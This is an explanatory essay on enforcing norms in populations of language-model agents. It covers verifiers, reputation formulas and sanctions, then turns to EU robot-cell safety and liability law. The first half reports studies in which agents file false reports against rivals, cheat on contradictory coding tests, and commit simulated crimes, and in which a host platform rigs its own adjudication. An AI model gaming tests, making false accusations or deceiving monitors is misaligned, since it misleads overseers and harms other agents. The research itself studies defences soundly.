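An obvious improvement is to verify a report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt had a language model read the reported agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason, then give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 led to removal. They chose a very small model (0.6 billion parameters) because a large platform would have to check many reports.

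A bad actor loses nothing when the verifier rejects its report, so it can try again in the next round. Suppose the verifier wrongly upholds one false report in ten, and its errors are independent. If a compliant agent faces ten false reports, the chance that the verifier rejects all of them is about 35% ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

The next mechanism removes the reporter whenever the verifier rejects a report. This stops repeated abuse, but it also removes agents that make honest mistakes and agents whose correct reports are wrongly rejected. If the verifier wrongly rejects one correct report in ten, an agent that files ten correct reports has only a 35% chance of staying.

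### Weighting reports by reputation

Both problems arise because the operator judges each report in isolation. Ye and Steinhardt therefore gave every agent a reputation that depends on its record as a reporter:

$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + f},$$

where $v$ is the number of its reports that the verifier upheld and $f$ the number it rejected. The constants $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ give a new agent a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

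When one agent reports another, the report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score. The verifier checks the target only once that score reaches 2/3. The operator then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets the score to zero. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but one false report lowers its reputation to 2/4, and a check then requires a second report. False reports reduce the weight of the reporter's later reports but never remove the reporter.

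The weakness of this formula is that an agent can pay for false reports with true ones. If it files two valid reports for every false one, its reputation stays at 2/3 indefinitely. A heavier penalty makes this more expensive. Each false report can count $k$ times, so that $kf$ replaces $f$ in the formula. The penalty can also escalate, so that the first false report counts $k$ times, the second $2k$ times, the third $3k$ times, and so on:

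$$\rho = \frac{\alpha + v}{\alpha + \beta + v + k\,\dfrac{f(f+1)}{2}} .$$

Take $k = 3$ and an agent with one valid and two false reports. With equal weights its reputation is $3/(4+2) = 0.50$. With the fixed heavier penalty it is $3/(4+6) = 0.30$, and with escalation it is $3/(4+3+6) = 0.23$. The differences grow as the agent files more reports:

| Penalty for false reports | Reputation after 1 valid and 2 false | Reputation after 10 valid and 20 false | Most false reports among 300 that keep reputation at 2/3 or above |
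|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.50 | 0.36 | 100 |
| Fixed, three times as heavy | 0.30 | 0.16 | 42 |
| Escalating | 0.23 | 0.02 | 9 |

At a reputation of 0.36, two reports are enough to trigger a check. At 0.02, it takes 36.

Escalation has a drawback that the short simulations would hardly show. Ye and Steinhardt prove that, under escalation, an agent's reputation falls towards zero if any constant share of its reports is rejected. They intend this for bad actors, but it also happens to an honest agent when the verifier is imperfect. If the verifier wrongly rejects a tenth of the agent's reports, its reputation is 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.55 after 40 and 0.36 after 100. The most diligent honest reporters would therefore lose influence over time. To limit this, an operator who runs a platform for years could let old rejected reports expire.

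### No mechanism won everywhere

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one had removed by each round. They used these shares to compute a score that is 1 if the mechanism does no better than removing agents at random, and higher if it removes mainly violators. The table gives the scores for the specially trained bad actors and for those prompted to abuse reports.

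| Mechanism | Marketing: trained | Marketing: told to abuse | Chatbots: trained | Chatbots: told to abuse | Fishing: trained | Fishing: told to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Verify first | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Remove false reporters | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| Reputation, equal weight | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
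| Reputation, escalating | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Escalation ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 conditions and used less of the verifier's time than "verify first" in eight. The researchers analysed the fixed heavier penalty only mathematically and did not include it in this comparison.

Removing false reporters came first in five conditions and escalation in four. In all five, the prompts hinted at or demanded abuse of the reports, so a false report was a good sign of a bad actor. But with the trained chatbots, removing false reporters scored 0.72, which is worse than chance. An operator who knows that attackers will flood the system with false reports might still choose it, but an operator who doesn't know what to expect is better off with escalation, whose lowest score was 1.77.

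Small differences between scores mean little. With trained advertisers, escalation scored 2.76 over eight random seeds but 3.40 over four seeds in a separate test of the penalty factor.

### Errors, labels and base rates

Calculating these scores requires first deciding which agents really broke the norms. Ye and Steinhardt used a larger language model than the verifier for this, and let it read the agents' private reasoning as well. This larger model agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents, but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the expensive model found. The agreement is fairly good, but the two models may share errors that a person would notice. The researchers also did not test agents that write their posts to deceive the verifier, an obvious next step for a capable attacker.

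The labels are also crude, because an agent counts as a violator if it breaks a norm even once in the run. An advertiser with one exaggerated claim gets the same label as one that lies in every post. The only penalty is permanent removal. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing milder ones, such as suspending an agent temporarily or making its posts less visible, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the incentive to comply.

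Hopefully, far fewer than half of the agents on most real platforms are violators, but when violators are rarer, a larger share of removals are mistaken. Suppose a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 10% of compliant agents. If half of all agents are violators, 86% of the agents it removes are violators, but if only 5% are violators, that figure drops to 24%.

None of the violations could physically hurt anyone. A deceptive advertisement can stay online for a round while others report it, and removing the advertiser still protects later readers. A robot that could run somebody over needs a guard to prevent the collision. Removing a robot can also be dangerous, for instance if it is holding up a load.

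### Will agents report at all?

The instructions for Ye and Steinhardt's agents made every agent responsible for reporting violations. Without such an instruction, many agents say nothing. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave teams of three agents programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass every test only by cheating. In 140 of the 420 teams, a scripted fourth teammate announced that it had cheated and that everyone did.

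About 30% of the agents in those teams mentioned the teammate's cheating in their final report to the user. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of reports and the other five models in 0% to 20%. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the teammate's message, so its failure to report the cheating was not a choice. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team's chat did not reliably change how often they reported the cheating.

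The Claude agents also never cheated, whereas the other models cheated in more than three quarters of cases after the teammate's message. An agent that has just cheated draws attention to itself if it reports a teammate for doing the same, which may explain part of the gap in reporting. If so, peer reporting works worst in populations where violations are already common, which is where an operator most needs it.

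Fees and fines can discourage honest reports as well. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, simulated 18 traders that could cheat by taking goods without delivering their own, and later added agents that always cheated. In one version, a victim could file a complaint for a fee of 1 point. It received 3 points if the complaint succeeded and paid a further 2 if it failed. Filing is therefore worthwhile when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

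$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.6 .$$

The adjudicator checked complaints against a public record of trades, so a trader that had been cheated should have been almost certain to win. But traders rarely complained, which Ng and Shen attribute to the fee and the fear of a fine. Honest traders earned 852 points under this system, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other. Each figure comes from a single run, but the result is a reason not to copy the rule that removes false reporters and announce it to everyone.

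### Do penalties change behaviour?

In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the mechanisms worked mainly by sorting agents rather than deterring them, so the results provide little evidence about deterrence. The instructions warned agents that a report could get its target banned but did not mention a penalty for false reports, and agents never learned which reports the verifier had upheld.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, tested penalties that do not remove the offender. Ten agents, all running on xAI's Grok, lived in a simulated town where they could punch, intimidate or rob each other and set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender lost points if the report was proven. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and reports were proven at about the rate that Australian police achieve. In the other,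 a signed record of every action was available as evidence.

With the record, the town's authorities could prove 92% of reports, compared with 42% without it. Agents committed 118 crimes over five runs with the record and 154 over five runs without it. The agents knew which version they were in, so the drop in crime may have come from the proof, from being told about it, or from both.

Sanctions made no visible difference to the main offender. This agent, Anchor, had instructions in its profile to create conflict. It committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Sanctioned agents typically committed their next crime within an hour of game time. Part of the reason may be that agents could expect to gain more points from crime than they lost. By the researchers' estimate, an agent gained 80 points from an act of intimidation and lost 210 if a report against it was proven,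 but agents reported only a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points. Agents would have had to report at least 38% of cases to make intimidation unprofitable.

This probably wouldn't have stopped Anchor, which treated being reported as more of the conflict it wanted. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes with the record and 28 without it, so more certain penalties may still influence agents that consider them. The experiment used one model and had one dominant offender, so it can't show how common each kind of agent is.

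Reporting also carried a risk, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. In Ye and Steinhardt's design, a removed agent can't retaliate and the remaining agents don't learn who reported whom, which is an advantage when sanctions are permanent.

### Who should impose the sanction?

Yan and colleagues distinguish enforcement by a central authority, by some of the agents, and by each agent on itself. Ye and Steinhardt combined the first two. Agents gather the evidence, and the operator checks it and removes violators.

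Letting agents punish each other directly has worked poorly in most recent experiments. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes the basic problem. An agent must give something up to punish another, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that results, so each agent would rather leave the punishing to others. When Ng and Shen's traders could spend 1 point to take 3 from a cheat, honest traders earned only 685 points, the lowest total of the eight systems tested.

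People do respond to this kind of punishment. In an experiment where players contribute tokens to a common pool, the chance to punish others raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same chance lowered language-model agents' final contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

A society can also punish members who fail to punish rule-breakers, but this can go wrong. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations in which agents developed this practice by themselves. When the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had punished the cheats.

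Another question is who is entitled to step in. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people how observers would react to everyday violations, such as a colleague taking credit for someone else's work. People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, and family and close friends in 22%. Six language models predicted more sanctions than people did, and the mismatch grew with social distance. The study tested the models' predictions of what people would do, not the models' own behaviour, but a designer who lets them decide when to intervene should probably not assume they will hold back.

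Agents may not choose punishment when they write their own rules. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) let groups of six agents propose and vote on rules in three games. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members pay to punish each other. An automatic search for good rules found this solution in a common-pool game, and its rules scored 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own. But when the game was changed so that contributions to the pool lost value, the search's fixed rules still forced everyone to contribute and did worst, at 0.48 compared with 0.54.

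A central authority spares individual agents the losses they would take by punishing others themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a monitor that watches a market and moves offenders through published stages of penalty and rehabilitation. Ng and Shen adapted the idea, using warnings, rising fines and then a suspension. Honest traders earned 1,288 points under this system, slightly more than with communication alone. They earned the most, 1,556 points, when they could hand a trade to a neutral mediator that made cheating impossible.

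The authority could also employ specialised reporters. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests agents that only observe and earn a reward for detecting secret cooperation between competitors. These agents would have no rivals to eliminate, which removes the motive behind most of the false reports in marketing and chatbots. But a reward for each detection could give them a new motive to accuse, so somebody would still have to verify their reports. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) likewise argues that any machine whistleblowing system needs verification and protection against false reports.

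All this assumes that the authority is honest. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. When the researchers programmed this host to cheat, it allowed 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints about those crimes, and upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept complaining, and no agent proposed expelling any of the host's agents.

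The remedy was to have each organisation check every action against its own copy of the record. An action went ahead only if every other organisation accepted it. Under this rule, the same cheats produced no crimes and no false convictions in five runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues designed the software that keeps this record, so they have an interest in the result, although they registered their plans in advance and published every run. The cheating organisation in their tests never tried to reject its rivals' lawful actions, the most obvious abuse of the new arrangement.

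## Factory robot cells and the legal duty to assess the whole installation

Penalties come too late to help a worker crushed by a factory robot, so European law imposes duties on companies before the robots start work. When a company combines several machines so that they work as one, somebody must assess the dangers of the whole installation and take responsibility for it in writing.

A *robot cell* is an area of a factory set up for robots to do a particular job. In an example cell, two arms from different makers assemble gearboxes. Arm A fits the gears and passes the housing to arm B, which screws on the lid. A mobile robot from a third maker brings parts, and a worker walks in to remove faulty housings. An *integrator*, a firm that turns robots into a working installation, designed the cell. The factory that employs the worker runs the cell.

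### Hazards that appear only after assembly

Suppose arm A swings towards the worker faster than she expected, and she steps back out of its reach and into the path of arm B. Neither maker could have found this danger by testing its own arm alone.

Suppose each arm takes half a second to stop after detecting a person, and its tip travels 0.3 m in that time. The worker, walking at 1.4 m/s, covers 0.7 m, so each arm must begin stopping while she is still 1 m away. In the cell, the gap between the areas that the two arms can reach is 1.5 m wide. Wherever she stands in it, she is within 1 m of at least one arm, and in the middle half metre she is within 1 m of both. If all the sensors work, at least one arm is always stopped while she is there. But if arm A blocks the view of arm B's sensor, arm B may detect her too late.

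The mobile robot adds another hazard. An arm that bumps into a person in open space pushes them away, but if the mobile robot has parked behind them, the arm clamps them against it. A force that is safe when the person can move away may not be safe when they are clamped.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If both arms are holding a housing and the emergency stop halts only arm A, arm B may pull the housing loose and drop it on the worker's foot.

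The two arms, the mobile robot and the worker form six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. The hazard created by the worker's step backwards involves a group of three, so an integrator who checks only pairs can miss it. Limits on pairs of robots could not prevent the overloaded lift for the same reason.

### What ISO 10218 requires of the robot and of the cell

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) divides ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, into two parts. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO treats as partly completed machinery. Part 2 covers the cell and the application, which includes the robot, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting equipment.

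This division makes sense because the same arm can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. ISO contrasts handling a hot metal bolt with handling a box of paper tissues. The new edition of Part 2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. A factory therefore can't make a cell safe just by buying an arm advertised as safe around people.

Part 2 has clauses on several of the hazards above. They cover how much of the cell each emergency stop controls, how several robots change operating modes, how to keep people from becoming trapped, and what to do about neighbouring cells. An annex sets limits for contact that clamps a person and for brief contact from which they can recoil.

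The mobile robot falls partly outside the standard, because Part 2 excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on mobile platforms or driverless trucks (ISO, 2025). Other standards cover those hazards. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and their systems, including how to prepare the zones where they drive. The American standard R15.08 has one part for makers of mobile robots and another for integrators who install a robot or a fleet at a site. A fleet raises questions that one robot does not, such as whether a vehicle waiting for another will block an emergency exit.

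The integrator of this cell has to combine standards for arms with standards for vehicles, because a mobile robot can comply with its own standard and still park where it traps the worker.

### Who becomes the manufacturer of the whole

ISO standards are voluntary, but safety requirements for machines sold or used in the European Union are mandatory. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) counts several machines as one if they "are arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end. Two arms that pass housings to each other under a shared control system meet this test.

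The company that puts the assembly on the market under its own name is its manufacturer, even if it made none of the robots. In this case, that company is the integrator. If the factory had bought the robots and built the cell for its own use, the factory would be the manufacturer.

| Company | Main safety duty | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of each arm | Meet the requirements that apply to an arm before installation | Declaration of incorporation, assembly instructions |
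| Maker of the mobile robot, if it is a complete machine | Assess the robot and reduce its risks | Declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
| Integrator | Assess the whole cell and reduce its risks | Declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
| Factory as employer | Protect workers while they use the cell | Depends on national law |

The integrator's risk assessment must include risks from interactions between the machines. The integrator must first eliminate hazards where it can, for example by moving the arms further apart. It must then protect people from the remaining hazards, perhaps with a better-placed sensor. It may rely on warnings and training only after taking both steps. By signing the declaration of conformity, the integrator assumes responsibility for the cell's compliance.

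The regulation also requires the safety controls of an assembly to work coherently across the whole installation. A stop control must be able to halt related equipment too, if leaving it running would be dangerous. The regulation settles whose order counts much better than Asimov's second law does. When a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls, so only one position can direct the cell at a time, but a person at any stop button can halt it.

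Compliance checks are weaker. For most cells, the integrator may assess conformity itself, without an outside examiner. National authorities can demand the integrator's documents and impose penalties, but an integrator that never considered the worker's step backwards may well certify the cell in good faith.

It is also unclear whether the mobile robot belongs to the assembly. If it serves only this cell and takes instructions from the cell's controller, it probably does. If it delivers parts all over the factory and only stops at the cell's entrance, the integrator could argue that it is a separate machine. The explanatory recitals to the EU regulation favour a broad assessment that covers interactions with other machines in a coordinated system. A cleaning robot passing through can trap the worker just as easily, but it is harder to include because it has a different purpose.

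### What changes in January 2027

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, Directive 2006/42/EC governs new machines. Treating an assembly as one machine isn't new, but the regulation puts more emphasis on software and on machines whose behaviour changes.

For example, software that performs a safety function and is sold separately now counts as a safety component. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in a machine's behaviour as it learns. An outside body must take part in assessing safety functions that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. If the integrator gave arm B such a function for detecting people, the integrator's own assessment of it would not be enough.

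The EU's rules for AI in machinery are still incomplete. In May 2026 the EU removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules of its AI Act, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery regulation instead. Ståhl and Romani, two trade-union officials, give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause.

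The machinery regulation will partly address this problem. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. But the records' stated purpose is to show national authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation does not give the driver a right to see them.

### A claim for €100,000 when one maker is insolvent

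If an accident happens despite these duties, a separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, they are *jointly and severally* liable, which means the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

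Suppose a defect makes arm A restart without warning. The worker jumps back, and arm B hits her because its sensor is also defective. Her losses come to €100,000, and a court finds both makers liable. National law divides the liability between the makers, assigning 40% to maker A and 60% to maker B. Maker B is insolvent and can pay only 5% of what it owes.

The worker claims the full €100,000 from maker A. Maker A then seeks €60,000 from maker B but recovers €3,000. The table compares this result with the result if both makers were solvent, and with the result under a rule that each maker owes the worker only its own share.

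| Situation | Worker receives | Maker A bears | Maker B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, both solvent | €100,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| Joint and several, B insolvent | €100,000 | €97,000 | €3,000 |
| Separate shares, B insolvent | €43,000 | €40,000 | €3,000 |

Under joint and several liability, each maker owes the worker the whole sum, but she can collect it only once. The rule moves a loss of €57,000 from her to maker A. This is hard on maker A, which was less at fault, but a maker can insure itself and choose its business partners more easily than a worker can investigate the finances of every company behind a cell.

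If the worker was also careless, the court may reduce the award. A 20% reduction would leave maker A owing her €80,000. But the makers can't reduce what they owe her by showing that somebody else, such as the factory, contributed to the accident. They can only try to recover money from the factory afterwards, if national law allows it.

The integrator is normally liable too, because a product's manufacturer is liable for defective components it built in. The worker can therefore claim against the company responsible for the cell without suing each component maker. For her, this avoids much of the difficulty of dividing blame within a team.

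She still has to prove that there was a defect and that it caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect if she shows that the cell violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such an injury, although the companies can try to rebut this. An integrator that ignored interactions between the arms could therefore have trouble defending itself in court as well as with the regulator.

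Joint and several liability helps only if at least two companies are liable. Suppose both arms worked as designed, and the sole defect was that the integrator put them too close together. The makers could argue that their arms were not defective, or that the design of the cell was to blame. A court would consider whether the makers should have foreseen the effect of other machines nearby, but it might still find only the integrator liable. If the integrator is insolvent, the worker may receive almost nothing under the directive. Countries may set up compensation schemes for such cases but don't have to.

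The integrator may also have to bear the full cost of compensating a worker when a small company's defective software caused the accident. It can't recover the money from that company if it agreed by contract not to seek repayment. Such agreements make it easier for small firms to sell software for robots, but reduce the financial pressure on them to make it safe.

### Responsibility for those who deploy the robots

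European law makes people responsible for the safety of machines, whereas Asimov's laws address the robot. In 2009, two engineers, Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University, proposed replacing Asimov's laws with three that also start with people. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) sets them out. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
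2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it also transfers control smoothly and follows the first two laws.

Woods points out that Asimov used his laws as a literary device and that his plots depend on gaps in them. Murphy and Woods also object that a robot is legally a product, so after an accident people will look for whoever built, instructed or failed to supervise it.

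Their first law suits the cell because it applies to the whole system of people and robots. Arm A can meet every standard for arms, but nobody may deploy it next to arm B until the combination is safe. But their law doesn't specify who has this duty. An integrator built the cell, a factory runs it, and a robot maker may still be updating its software. European law fills this gap by identifying a manufacturer for the assembly.

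The second law means that the robots should treat people differently according to their roles. In the cell, a technician might be allowed to move an arm slowly while standing beside it, and an operator might be allowed to start normal production. A visitor should not be able to do either, but the arms must still stop for the visitor. Roles do not settle every conflict. If the operator wants to start the cell while the technician is inside, the robots also need a rule that gives stopping priority over starting, as the machinery regulation does.

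Woods illustrates the third law with a robot at the edge of a drop. It should normally refuse to drive over, but a person may need it to, and then control has to pass smoothly to the right person. Suppose arm B in the cell is holding a housing above the bench when its camera fails. If the arm switches control to the technician immediately, the housing may fall before she is ready. For a smooth transfer, the arm would hold the housing still, alert her to the camera failure and wait until she confirms that she has taken over. If she doesn't respond, the arm needs a safe way to put the housing down by itself.

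Murphy and Woods offered general principles rather than a tested design. The second and third laws require robots to recognise people's roles and judge when to hand over control. The first law is the easiest to apply today because companies can follow it regardless of what their robots can understand.

### When the robots and their software change

All these duties work best when somebody can describe the installation before it starts. If a cell has $n$ members, counting people, the number of groups with at least two members is

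$$2^n - n - 1 .$$

This gives 11 groups for the original cell and 1,013 for one with ten members. An integrator doesn't have to examine each group separately, since a fence or a speed limit can make many of them safe at once. But each additional member more than doubles the number of groups in which something could go wrong.

Software changes can also make an old assessment wrong. Suppose the factory installs a program that makes arm B move faster. Under the machinery regulation, this change is a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. These include adding a barrier or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part of the cell.

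This rule deals well with one large change, but it is less clear how it applies if the factory raises the arm's speed by 3% ten times. The arm ends up 34% faster, although perhaps no single step would have required a new protective device. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by an industry association, notes that the official guide to the regulation, including its advice on substantial modification, was still in preparation in April 2026.

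Updates from outside suppliers are even harder to manage. The maker of the mobile robot may change how the robot chooses routes without knowing that a new route blocks the worker's way out. The integrator knows the layout but may not know about the update. The factory could require every supplier to announce updates in advance and let the integrator test them before they reach the cell. This would prevent many surprises but delay urgent security fixes.

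The integrator can reduce the problem by assessing a range of robots and programs from the start. For example, it could admit any mobile robot that weighs less than 200 kg, travels at no more than 1 m/s, obeys the cell's stop signal and never parks in the worker's exit route. If the integrator shows that the cell is safe with every robot that meets these conditions, the factory can replace one with another without a full reassessment. Like the certified promises between shielded agents, this depends on every robot keeping to the conditions. It also fits the law, because a change that the manufacturer foresaw and planned is not a substantial modification.

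The duty to assess an assembly works less well if robots from different companies come and go without a common purpose. Two delivery robots that meet in an office lobby may not form an assembly, in which case no company has to sign a declaration for the pair. The building's owner could set conditions for entry, but on a public street no single owner controls entry. The machinery regulation also excludes ordinary motor vehicles, so the duty does not extend to robotaxis from rival firms at the same junction.
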